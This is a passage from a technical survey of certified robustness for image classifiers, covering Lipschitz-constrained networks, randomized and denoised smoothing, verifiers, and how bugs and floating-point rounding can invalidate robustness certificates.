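About n parameters can be enough to fit the labels, but fitting them with a small Lipschitz constant takes about n·d. This result assumes that the labels are noisy, that the network's training error is below the noise level, and that the parameters are moderate in size. It also assumes that the inputs come from a distribution, such as a high-dimensional Gaussian, on which every Lipschitz function stays close to its average.

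For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million, roughly the number of parameters in current certified networks. For ImageNet at the usual resolution, it is about 190 billion, nearly a hundred times the number in the largest LipNeXt. These figures are only a rough guide because the formula leaves out constant factors, the labels are mostly clean, and photographs vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels.

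Network size does not seem to be the main obstacle, at least on CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs without the usual data augmentation and with a loss that demanded very large margins. One of them, an eight-layer network with no convolutions, certified almost every training image at radius 1, seven times the standard radius, but did much worse on test images. By contrast, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson report that Lipschitz networks fail to fit even small data sets such as CIFAR-100. Their much shorter training could explain the difference.

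### Why robust classifiers need more data

If constrained networks fit the training images but do poorly on new ones, they may have too little training data. Prach and Lampert prove that this can happen even when ordinary classification is trivial. In their example, every coordinate of the input except the last is randomly 1 or −1. An arbitrary rule maps these coordinates to a label, also 1 or −1, and the last coordinate is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

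An ordinary classifier can always get the label right by reading it from the last coordinate of the input. An attacker who may move the input by δ can set that coordinate to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the labeling rule from the other coordinates. The rule is arbitrary, so knowing the label for one combination of those coordinates doesn't help the learner predict the label for any other.

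With 50,000 training examples, the construction uses 23 inputs. The first 22 have about 4.2 million possible combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them. The learner can only guess on the rest, so its robust accuracy averages at most 50.6%. Reaching 75% would take at least two million examples, even though the rule itself is a perfectly robust classifier.

Image classes are far more regular than an arbitrary rule, so the theorem alone does not explain results on photographs. Prach and Lampert therefore looked for the same conditions in CIFAR-10. They ranked the 3,072 directions in which the images vary by the amount of variation along each, then trained ordinary networks on images reduced to some of these directions.

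| Directions kept | Share of the variance | Test accuracy of an ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% |
| 513–3,072 | 2% | 85% |
| 2,049–3,072 | 0.02% | 39% |

An ordinary network can reach 85% accuracy using details that contain only 2% of the variance. A small perturbation can overwrite such faint details, so a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot draw a large margin from them. The first 16 directions are strong enough to withstand such a perturbation, and a 1-Lipschitz network could certify 97% of the training images from them, but they generalise poorly. When Prach and Lampert kept only the first 16 directions and those from 513 onwards, an ordinary network reached 86% accuracy on test images, but robust accuracy was only 35%. The removed middle directions seem to matter most for robust classification.

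They then trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10, with more epochs for the smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about 5 points. At that rate, going from 61.7% to about 82% would take four doublings, or 800,000 images. The gain per doubling would probably shrink, since their MNIST results level off as accuracy approaches 100%. Extra computation on the same images also helped, but much less.

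Adversarially trained networks, whose robustness is unproven, have a similar problem. On CIFAR-10, with each pixel value allowed to change by up to 0.031, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network withstood a PGD attack on 93% of the training images and 44% of the test images. They found that dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, narrowed this kind of gap. With the TRADES loss, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged.

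### Can generated images fill the gap?

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so researchers have used diffusion models to generate more in the same style. Brau and colleagues report that Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024) gained up to 8 points of certified accuracy this way, and that Altstidl and colleagues (2024) found steady improvement as the number of generated images grew. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson collected results for networks trained with and without generated images, including a LipNeXt with 256 million parameters.

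| Network and data set | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | 81.6% → 87.2% | 70.6% → 78.3% | 42.5% → 54.5% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% → 88.2% | 73.2% → 79.2% | 43.3% → 54.9% |
| BRONet, CIFAR-100 | 54.3% → 61.6% | 40.2% → 49.1% | 20.3% → 27.2% |
| LipNeXt, CIFAR-100 | 57.4% → 62.1% | 44.1% → 51.2% | 22.2% → 27.5% |
| BRONet, ImageNet | 49.3% → 52.3% | 37.6% → 40.7% | – |

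Clean and certified accuracy both rise in every row, which doesn't happen when one raises the temperature in the loss. On CIFAR-10 the largest gain is about 12 points, at a radius of 108/255. ImageNet gains least, perhaps because it already has more than a million real images.

Training on generated data may require an impractical amount of computation long before it closes the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial training, again without certificates. Brau and colleagues report that the best adversarially trained network for CIFAR-10 trained on 300 million generated images, used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and reached 74% accuracy under attack. Bartoldson and colleagues' fitted trend levels off near 90%, and reaching that would take about 10³⁰ operations, a billion times as many. Their attacks change every pixel value by a limited amount, so the figures do not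 transfer directly to Euclidean certificates.

### Do larger networks help?

Earlier Lipschitz networks soon stopped improving as they grew. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson tested whether LipNeXt scales better, using 400 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. The first four rows vary the width, and the last three vary the depth.

| Blocks | Width | Parameters (approx.) | Clean accuracy | Certified at radius 1 |
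|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1,024 | 64M | 40.5% | 22.9% |
| 32 | 2,048 | 256M | 45.8% | 26.2% |
| 32 | 2,896 | 512M | 48.5% | 28.2% |
| 32 | 4,096 | 1B | 51.7% | 30.0% |
| 8 | 2,048 | 64M | 30.7% | 22.4% |
| 64 | 2,048 | 512M | 47.0% | 26.9% |
| 128 | 2,048 | 1B | 47.5% | 26.8% |

Making the network wider adds about 1.8 points of certified accuracy for each doubling of its parameters, with no sign of levelling off. Extra depth stops helping after about 64 blocks. Small differences are unreliable, because the network with 128 blocks and a width of 2,048 certifies 26.8% in one of the paper's comparisons and 28.9% in another. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson conclude that 32 blocks is the best depth for a billion parameters, but its lead over 64 blocks is only 0.4 points.

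LipNeXt still gains from size, but slowly. Going from one to two billion parameters raised its certified accuracy on all 1,000 ImageNet classes by 1.3 points at radius 1 and 0.9 points at 36/255. At 36/255, generated images gave BRONet a gain more than three times as large without making the model bigger.

On small data sets, enlarging the network improves certified accuracy only if the training data grow too. Without generated images, enlarging LipNeXt from 64 to 256 million parameters lowered its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Even larger networks had higher clean accuracy but lower certified accuracy, a pattern known as robust overfitting. With generated images, going from 256 to 512 million parameters raised certified accuracy at 36/255 from 79.2% to 81.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 51.2% to 55.2% on CIFAR-100.

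### Why not use a transformer?

Transformers have gained more from scale than any other architecture, but their central operation, self-attention, has no global Lipschitz constant. An image transformer cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers, called a token. Self-attention replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens, giving more weight to those that have a larger dot product with the token being replaced.

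Two tokens that are single numbers, a and b, are enough to show the problem. With all learned weights set to 1, the new value of the first token is

p·a + (1 − p)·b, where p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(a − b)))

At a = 0, the two tokens get equal weight, and the output changes at a rate of ½ + b²/4 as a changes. That rate is 25.5 if b is 10 and about 2,500 if b is 100, so no single constant bounds it for all inputs. The rate grows with the square of b because b affects how fast the weights shift and is also one of the values they average. Restricting the tokens to a bounded range makes the constant finite, but it can still be very large.

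One substitute, from Kim and colleagues (2021), replaces the dot product with the negative squared distance between tokens. In the example, p becomes 1/(1 + e^(−(a − b)²)), and the output changes by at most about 1.3 times the change in a. A distant token would still move the average a long way if it had much weight, but it now gets almost none. Brau and colleagues note that the bound for this kind of attention gets worse as the number of tokens grows.

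Like attention, the layer normalisation used throughout transformers needs replacing. It divides each token by the spread of its values, so it can amplify a change without limit when the spread is close to zero. LipsFormer (2023) replaces it with a step that only subtracts the mean. It also replaces the dot product with a scaled cosine similarity and weights the residual connections.

LipNeXt keeps the general layout of modern transformers but avoids the problem by using shifts instead of attention to mix patches. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks, and they consider Lipschitz attention more useful so far for stabilizing training than for certification.

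## Which certificates need no Lipschitz constraint in training?

Randomised smoothing can certify a classifier without constraining its weights. It classifies an image by a vote over many noisy copies, and the noise limits how fast the vote can change as the image changes. Other methods bound a network's outputs around one image at a time, without computing a Lipschitz constant. These methods can tighten the bounds but can't move the decision boundary, so they also work best on networks trained for them.

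### How noise creates a Lipschitz bound

Smoothing turns any classifier f, called the base classifier, into a smoothed classifier g. To classify an image, g adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs f on the result, and repeats this many times. It then predicts the class that f returns most often.

Let p_A be the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common class, and p_B the probability that it gets the runner-up. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that g keeps its prediction within

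radius = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. If σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.9 and p_B is 0.05, the radius is about 0.73.

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) derive this radius, again as a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*. The score of a class is Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the share of noisy copies that get that class. Whatever f is, this score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. A perturbation of length r can therefore lower the winner's score by at most r/σ and raise a rival's by at most r/σ. The two scores can meet only once 2r/σ equals the original gap between them, and solving for r gives the formula.

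An example with one input shows where 1/σ comes from. Suppose f answers A below some threshold t and B above it. Because f jumps at t, it has no finite Lipschitz constant. But the probability that x plus noise falls below t is Φ((t − x)/σ), and applying Φ⁻¹ gives (t − x)/σ, a straight line with slope −1/σ. Cohen and colleagues show that this is the worst case, because among all base classifiers with the same p_A at an image, p_A falls fastest in a given direction for the one with a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction.

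Network B from the earlier sections has its decision boundary at 0.05, and its global Lipschitz constant certifies a radius of only 0.05 at x = 1. Smoothing uses only the network's decisions, not its scores. With σ = 0.5, about 97% of the noisy copies of x = 1 land on the correct side, and the certified radius is 0.95, the full distance to the boundary. This assumes that the network predicts the first class for all negative inputs. At x = 0 the radius is still 0.05, because smoothing doesn't move a single flat boundary.

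For more complicated networks, g and f can have different boundaries. Smoothing builds and certifies a new classifier, g, instead of finding a better bound for f, so its certificate doesn't contradict the earlier result that no calculation can certify an image beyond its distance to f's boundary.

### Coping with the noise

The formula holds for any f, but the radius is useful only if f classifies most noisy copies correctly. This is hard because the noise is much larger than the certified radius. An ImageNet picture of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical length of 194, while a certified radius for such a picture is around 1.

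An ordinary network is not trained on the noisy images used in randomized smoothing, so Cohen and colleagues train the base classifier on images with noise of the same σ. The weights remain unconstrained, and Leino and colleagues assume that adding the noise has a negligible effect on training time.

Training more specifically for the vote helps a great deal. Salman and colleagues look for perturbations that lower the average probability of the correct class over several noisy copies, then train on noisy versions of the perturbed images. Averaging the probabilities before computing the loss matters because an attack on the separate losses can succeed by making a few copies go badly wrong, even though each counts for only one vote. For example, if the correct class gets a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.0001 on another, the average probability is 0.45, which gives a loss of 0.8,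 while the average of the two separate losses is 4.7.

The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. The last row adds pre-training and semi-supervised learning, which also uses unlabelled images.

| Training of the base classifier | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 61% | 43% | 22% |
| Noisy images and attacks on the vote | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| The same, with pre-training and semi-supervised learning | 81% | 63% | 37% |

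All three rows use the same certification method, so the gains come entirely from better base classifiers. Salman and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training of the base classifier gives noticeably less certified robustness than their method. Smoothing does not require constraining the weights, but training aimed at the certificate still improves its results.

### Adding a denoiser to a finished classifier

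Denoised smoothing leaves the classifier unchanged and puts a second network, the denoiser, in front of it to remove most of the noise from the image. The radius formula holds for any base classifier, so it also holds for the denoiser and classifier together, and the proof doesn't change.

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this method and reported large improvements over smoothing a pretrained classifier directly. One can train the denoiser to reproduce the clean image, or to make the classifier give the same answer as on the clean image. The results almost matched those of Cohen and colleagues when training had access to the classifier's internals, but fell short when only its answers to submitted images were available, as with an online image-recognition service.

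Diffusion models made the denoiser much better. A diffusion model learns to remove noise at many levels, so one can pick the level that matches σ and remove the noise in a single step. Taking many smaller steps is slower, and *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) points out that errors also build up until the result differs substantially from the clean image.

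Carlini and colleagues (2022) combined an existing diffusion model and classifier without retraining either. They certified 71% of ImageNet at radius 0.5, about 30 points more than the earlier denoisers. LipNeXt's best result at the much smaller radius of 36/255 is 41.2%. The comparison isn't matched for model size or training data, but it shows that a strong certificate doesn't require constraining the classifier's weights.

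Denoised smoothing is the clearest case of adding control after training. It still depends on a network trained to handle noise, but that network doesn't have to be the classifier.

### What smoothing certifies and what it costs

Smoothing without a denoiser also certifies more images than recent Lipschitz networks, except at small radii. On CIFAR-10, the method in the last row of the table above certifies 63% of images at radius 0.5. The largest LipNeXt, trained with generated images, certifies 55.8% at the smaller radius of 108/255 (about 0.42). At 36/255 (about 0.14), the two are roughly level. LipNeXt certifies 81.7%, and the smoothed classifier that certifies 81% at radius 0.25 must certify at least as many at this smaller radius. Each smoothing figure comes from the classifier that did best at that radius, while LipNeXt's figures come from a single network.

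The gap is larger on ImageNet. At radius 1, the smoothed ResNet-50 that Cohen and colleagues tested in 2019 has a certified accuracy of 37%, while the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt has 22.4%. The 37% comes from only 500 images, but its standard error is about two points, far less than the gap.

Smoothing also lowers accuracy. More noise reduces the Lipschitz constant 1/σ but hides more of the image. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifiers were 67% accurate with σ = 0.25, 57% with σ = 0.5 and 44% with σ = 1, compared with about 76% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Certified accuracy was 49% at radius 0.5 for the σ = 0.25 classifier and 12% at radius 3 for the σ = 1 classifier.

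The main cost is computation. Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a deep network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. They classify 100 noisy copies to guess the most common class.
2. They classify another 100,000 and count how many get that class.
3. They compute a lower limit for p_A that is valid with 99.9% confidence, and use 1 minus this limit for p_B.
4. If the limit for p_A is above ½, they report the radius. Otherwise they abstain.

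Certifying one image took 15 seconds on CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds on ImageNet. At that rate, certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images would take about two months on a single graphics card. A Lipschitz network needs only one forward pass to certify an image.

Predicting without a certificate takes much less time. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, predicting from 100 noisy copies of an image took 0.15 seconds. But the classifier abstained on 12% of the images because the vote was too close, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

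Sampling also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same class, the lower bound on p_A stays just below 1, so the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. A larger radius requires more noise or many more samples.

In 2021, smoothing and Lipschitz networks were more closely matched. Leino and colleagues compared smoothing with GloRo, a Lipschitz method, using small networks with the same layer sizes. On CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255, smoothing certified 64.2% and took more than ten hours for the test set, while GloRo certified 58.4% in under a second. GloRo certified more than smoothing on MNIST at radius 1.58 (62.8% to 59.1%) and on Tiny-ImageNet (22.4% to 16.9%).

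### How much does the small chance of error matter?

Each smoothing certificate has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, which allows about ten invalid certificates on average over 10,000 images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson consider even this rate unacceptable where security is critical, and add that lowering it takes significantly more noisy copies of each image.

Making errors much less likely requires only moderately more sampling, at least when the vote is unanimous. If all n copies get the same class, the lower limit for p_A is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed probability of error. Reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million requires only twice as many copies for the same limit. If the number of copies stays at 100,000, the largest possible radius falls from about 3.8σ to 3.6σ. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depends little on α.

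The probability of error never reaches zero, so this method is unsuitable for applications that require an absolute guarantee. If a one-in-a-million risk is acceptable, the computing time may be a bigger obstacle.

### Following a range of inputs through the network

Interval bounds start with a range for every pixel and carry it through the network to the scores, using the same kind of neuron ranges as the local bounds described earlier. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, no perturbation within the starting ranges can change the prediction.

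Interval bounds are loose for the earlier network ReLU(3x) − ReLU(2x). At x = 1 its score is 1, and the score stays positive until x reaches 0, so the true radius is 1. If x varies by up to r, the first neuron's output can fall to 3 − 3r and the second's can rise to 2 + 2r, so the interval lower bound on the score is 1 − 5r. This is positive only for r below 0.2, a fifth of the true radius, because interval bounds allow one neuron's output to fall while the other's rises, although both depend on the same x.

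Convex relaxations keep track of such connections. They bound each neuron by linear functions of the input, so in this example they can calculate 3x − 2x = x and certify a radius of 1. They become loose only when a ReLU neuron could be either on or off. If its input z can range from −1 to 3, the relaxation allows any output between max(0, z) and the line 0.75(z + 1). At z = 0 this permits outputs up to 0.75, although the true output is 0. Each such neuron adds error, and later layers can amplify it.

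On an ordinary network, these errors can grow until the certificate is useless, much as they do with the product bound. A similar remedy, certified training, calculates the worst possible scores within the radius and minimises the classification loss on them, which pushes the weights towards values that keep the ranges narrow.

Gowal and colleagues trained networks this way in 2019 and found that even plain interval bounds can work well. These bounds are usually loose, but with a suitable loss and training schedule, the network adapts until the bounds are tight. GloRo training has the same effect on the product bound.

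Certified training can also restrict a network severely. KW, the convex-relaxation method in the earlier comparison with GloRo, classified only 60.1% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, about 17 percentage points below GloRo. Cohen and colleagues report that KW's developers explained this by observing that training often drives many of the network's filters to exactly zero.

### Exact verifiers

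A complete verifier either proves that a prediction is robust at a given radius or finds a perturbation that changes it. It can do this by splitting the problem into two cases for each ReLU neuron that might be on or off. Once every neuron is fixed as on or off, the network is linear and easy to check. Good bounds let the verifier discard many cases early, but the number of cases can still double with each uncertain neuron.

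In principle, complete verifiers require no special training. They would be most useful for a network that seems robust but lacks a proof, like Leino and colleagues' smaller MNIST classifier. Given enough time, a verifier would determine whether the network is robust at a given radius around each image. Brau and colleagues note that one can also use these yes-or-no answers to find a radius, by repeatedly halving the range in which it must lie. Ten rounds narrow that range about a thousandfold.

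In practice, exact verification also depends on training. Cohen and colleagues reported in 2019 that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 neuron outputs, and that networks of this size could be verified only after training that limited what they could express. Brau and colleagues wrote in 2026 that even relaxation-based verifiers, which are faster, were too slow for real-time use.

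More computing power would not make a steep network robust. The attack fooled Leino and colleagues' ordinary network on many CIFAR-10 images, and even a perfect verifier could not certify those images, because a harmful perturbation exists for each of them.

### When every pixel can change a little

All the radii so far measure Euclidean length. Another common measure, written ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single pixel value. A Euclidean certificate covers some ℓ∞ perturbations, but it needs a large radius to cover all those up to a useful size. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by ε gives a perturbation of length 55.4ε, so covering changes of up to 8/255 per value takes a Euclidean radius of about 1.74. Salman and colleagues' best smoothed classifier certifies 25% of CIFAR-10 at radius 1.75. On a full-size ImageNet picture, a Euclidean radius of 1 covers changes of only about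 two thirds of a brightness level per value.

One can instead compute the product bound for ℓ∞ directly. The constant of a linear layer is then its largest row sum, the most that the absolute values in any row add up to. Leino and colleagues found the resulting bound loose, and a small example shows why. Take the orthogonal matrix

W with rows (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71)

Applying W twice returns the original input, so the true Lipschitz constant of the two layers is 1. The Euclidean product bound is also 1, but each row sum is 1.41, so the ℓ∞ product bound is 2. With 1,024 inputs, the same construction has row sums of 32, so the ℓ∞ product bound for two layers is 1,024, although the true constant is still 1.

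Orthogonal layers solve this problem for Euclidean length because they can mix their inputs and still preserve every distance. For ℓ∞, the only square matrices that preserve every distance reorder the inputs or change their signs, so any square layer that mixes inputs must shrink or enlarge some distances. Small ℓ∞ constants are still possible. The approximation theorem for GroupSort networks in the previous section uses this kind of constraint, but it gives no method for training such networks.

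ℓ∞-distance networks avoid the problem by replacing the linear layer. Each neuron stores a list of weights w and outputs the largest difference between its inputs and those weights:

output = max over j of |xⱼ − wⱼ| + b

With weights (1, 3) and inputs (2, 5), the differences are 1 and 2, and the output is the larger difference plus the bias, 2 + b. If each input changes by at most 0.1, each difference also changes by at most 0.1, so the output stays between 1.9 + b and 2.1 + b. The same reasoning applies to any weights, so every neuron of this kind has an ℓ∞ Lipschitz constant of 1, as does a network made of them. The certified radius is therefore half the margin.

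The architecture of these networks limits their Lipschitz constant, so they need no spectral norms or limits on their weights. They are hard to train because a neuron's output depends only on the input that differs most from its corresponding weight, which leaves almost all of the neuron's weights without a gradient. Zhang, Cai and colleagues, who proposed the networks in 2021, start training with a smoother measure of distance that depends on all the inputs and gradually bring it closer to the maximum difference.

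## What still has to be checked after training?

After training, the Lipschitz bound used for certification still has to be shown to be at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant. Controlling the bound during training does not guarantee this, because a training loss can steer the weights using an estimate that only rises and falls with the true bound. The certified radius is the margin divided by the bound, so if the bound is 1% too low, every radius is about 1% too large, and a perturbation within that extra distance may change the prediction.

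If the product bound is loose, an underestimate of it may still exceed the true Lipschitz constant, which can hide the error. Networks trained for certification have much less of this slack because their training makes the bound tight, so they need a more careful final computation than ordinary networks. That computation only has to run once, so it can take far longer than the estimates used in training.

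### Power iteration approaches the norm from below

Power iteration approaches a layer's spectral norm from below, because each estimate is the factor by which the layer stretches one vector, and the norm is the largest such factor.

Take the matrix W with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), whose singular values are 3 and 1. Each round multiplies the current vector by W and then by its transpose:

- The starting vector (1, 0) becomes (2, 1) when multiplied by W, so the first estimate is √5, or 2.236.
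- One round turns (1, 0) into (5, 4), which W stretches by a factor of 2.984.
- Another round gives (41, 40), which W stretches by a factor of 2.9998.

Stopping at the first estimate would make the certified radius 34% too large. After one round, the error falls to 0.5%. But errors multiply across layers, so eight such layers would make the radius about 4% too large. The estimate often converges much more slowly for large matrices than for this one, because many of their singular values are close to the largest.

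Waiting until the estimate stops changing doesn't guarantee that it is correct. If the starting vector is (1, −1), which is perpendicular to the direction that W stretches most, the estimate is 1 in every round. A start that differs from (1, −1) by about one part in a million gives 1.000 for the first four rounds and only reaches 2.94 in the seventh. A random start is rarely this close to perpendicular, but a proof has to rule out the possibility.

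### Gram iteration approaches it from above

*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) replaces power iteration with Gram iteration, which Delattre and colleagues published in 2023. Gram iteration starts from the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the largest singular value because it is the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values.

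The Frobenius norm alone is too loose. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports that, on networks with eight to twelve hidden layers, simple formulas of this kind overestimated each hidden layer's norm by a factor of 4 to 16. Multiplied over the layers, the overestimate grew to a factor of between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰, enough to make every certificate useless.

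Gram iteration tightens the bound by repeatedly replacing the matrix A with AᵀA. This squares every singular value, so the largest soon becomes much larger than the rest and the Frobenius norm comes close to it. Taking one square root per round undoes the squaring. For the matrix W above, the first round gives the rows (5, 4) and (4, 5), and the second gives (41, 40) and (40, 41).

| Rounds | Power iteration | Gram iteration |
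|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.236 | 3.162 |
| 1 | 2.984 | 3.009 |
| 2 | 2.9998 | 3.00006 |

Both methods approach 3, but Gram iteration gives a valid bound at every step. Stopping early only makes the certified radius smaller than it could be.

The numbers grow so quickly that after ten rounds on W they would be too large for the usual 64-bit format, so the program has to rescale the matrix every round. Tobler and colleagues also cut each entry to 16 decimal places to keep the arithmetic manageable. They calculate an upper limit on the resulting error and add it to the bound.

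Gram iteration also needs far more computation than power iteration, because it multiplies matrices by matrices instead of by vectors. For a layer with 3,072 inputs and 512 outputs, a round of power iteration takes about 3 million multiplications, while a round of Gram iteration can take 29 billion. Tobler and colleagues used exact fractions throughout, which also slowed each multiplication. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes for their MNIST network and 19 hours for their CIFAR-10 network.

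Murray reduced the CIFAR-10 time to 19.5 seconds on a laptop. Most of the work now runs in ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, with a proven limit on the rounding error. The program also uses AAᵀ instead of AᵀA when AAᵀ is smaller, since both give the same spectral norm. For the layer with 3,072 inputs, this shrinks the matrix from 3,072 × 3,072 to 512 × 512. The bounds agree with those from exact fractions to within a few parts in a hundred billion, so computing time is no longer a good reason to certify a network of this kind with power iteration.

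### Errors in the certification program

The program that applies the theorem also has to be checked, because a mistake in it can make a certificate wrong even when the theorem is correct. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in the published code for GloRo, the penalty-based method described earlier. One made the computed Lipschitz constants too small for some networks, another was in the final comparison of scores, and the third came from rounding. They reported the first two, which were programming mistakes, to the developers.

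Tobler and colleagues demonstrated the effect on an ordinary MNIST network with an accuracy of 98.45%. They altered its weights to trigger the first flaw while leaving its behaviour essentially unchanged. The GloRo code then classified correctly and certified 98.42% of the test images at radius 1.58. For 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, all of them certified by the code, they found adversarial examples within that distance. At most 13.2% of the images can therefore be robust at this radius.

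To rule out such mistakes, they wrote their own certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. The programmer states what each part of the code must guarantee, and Dafny tries to prove that it does so for every possible input. Tobler and colleagues proved three guarantees in this way:

- The program's bound on each layer's spectral norm is never too low.
- The product of these bounds limits how fast the difference between any two scores can change.
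- If the program certifies an image, no input within the radius gets a different prediction.

The proof assumes some standard facts of linear algebra, including the two facts about matrix norms that Gram iteration relies on. It covers only dense networks (those without convolutions) that use ReLU and have no biases. Dafny checks the certifier once, so certifying a larger network does not make the proof harder.

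Tobler and colleagues then trained three networks with GloRo's code and certified them with both programs. The verified certifier gave a certified accuracy of 95.40% on MNIST at radius 0.3, which is 0.01 percentage points below the GloRo figure. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141 it gave 35.95%, which is 0.22 points lower. The flaws therefore made little difference on networks that nobody had tampered with, and GloRo's published results are probably about right. Tobler and colleagues conclude that the original code is good enough for training, but that a verified program should issue the certificates in safety-critical uses.

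### Rounding errors

The theorems about Lipschitz constants assume exact real numbers, but computers round their results. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits. In that format, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0 instead of 1.

Rounding can affect both the certifier and the network. Tobler and colleagues removed it from the certifier by using exact fractions, but their proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic. In practice, a small change to the input can change which way a value is rounded, which moves a score by a fixed amount. Murray points out that the running network is therefore not a Lipschitz function, so no Lipschitz constant can account for the rounding.

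Murray tested whether this ever makes a certificate false by looking for inputs that the verified certifier had certified at some tiny radius, but that had a neighbour within that radius with a different prediction. To find candidates, Murray pushed a test image across the decision boundary and then moved back until reaching an input right beside the boundary. The search found false certificates for all three of Tobler and colleagues' networks.

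| Number format | Radii of the false certificates | Largest as a share of the radius 0.141 |
|---|---|---|
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ | less than a trillionth |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.0014% |
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ | 6% |

In 32-bit arithmetic, the false certificates had radii at least 70,000 times smaller than the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3. Murray also attacked certified test images at the standard radii and found no false certificates on these networks. Most images pass the test by more than they need to, and the bound is somewhat loose, so the total slack is far larger than the rounding error.

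The slack is not enough if someone chooses the weights to magnify rounding errors. Murray built such networks with almost the same accuracy and certificates as the originals. At the standard radii, attacks refuted 0.25% of the certificates on MNIST, 2.5% on Fashion MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 7.9% on CIFAR-10. This matters mainly for networks from an untrusted source.

Murray's solution keeps the ordinary Lipschitz constant and adds a separate allowance for rounding. If K limits how fast the gap between two scores can change, the test at radius ε becomes

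margin > K · ε + E₁ + E₂

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image itself, and E₂ bounds the error at any other input within the radius. Both are calculated layer by layer. Each layer can multiply the error it receives by roughly its spectral norm, and adds new rounding error in proportion to the size of the numbers it handles. The program also checks that no number can become too large for the format.

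The table shows certified accuracy in 32-bit arithmetic. The last column uses a tighter allowance, which Murray obtains by also running the network in 64-bit arithmetic and measuring how much the two runs' values differ. EMNIST is a dataset of handwritten letters and digits, here in 62 classes.

| Data set | Radius | Rounding ignored | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
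| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |

The allowance for rounding lowers certified accuracy by a point or less, except on CIFAR-10, where it removes more than half of the certified accuracy. CIFAR-10 images are longer as vectors, so the network handles larger numbers, and the radius ε is smaller. As a result, the allowance on CIFAR-10 is on average slightly larger than K · ε, which more than doubles the margin an image needs. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because the EMNIST network has the same architecture.

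The certificates lost on CIFAR-10 may still have been correct, because the allowance covers the worst case at every layer and the attacks found no real failures. The allowance is small enough in 64-bit arithmetic that every network keeps all its certificates, but so large in 16-bit arithmetic that no image is certified.

Accounting for rounding can reduce the share of inputs certified even more with other kinds of verifier. DeepPoly, which uses a convex relaxation, certified 41.3% of CIFAR-10 when rounding was ignored, though for a smaller set of perturbations. Including 32-bit rounding cut this to 3.0%, even though Murray's version of the calculation left out part of the rounding error.

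Murray checked the theory with Rocq, another proof checker, but the program that produced these results is unverified Python code. It handles only dense ReLU networks. Murray expects the theory to cover ordinary convolutions too, but residual connections and specialised hardware arithmetic would need further work.

Built-in constraints also need a final check, because programs satisfy them only approximately. SOC truncates a series, for example, and Hu, Hu and Fredrikson train LipNeXt with 16-bit numbers. To correct for small deviations, one can compute an upper bound on each layer's norm from the final weights and divide the certified radius by the product of these bounds, which reduces the radius very little.

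### What a valid certificate does not cover

A certificate can be valid even when the prediction is wrong. The verified certifier certifies 46.1% of CIFAR-10 test images at radius 0.141, but only 36.0% are both certified and correct, so about 22% of the certificates are for wrong predictions. On MNIST the share is below 0.4%. Brau and colleagues note that certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer when the prediction is made, which no current method comes close to providing.

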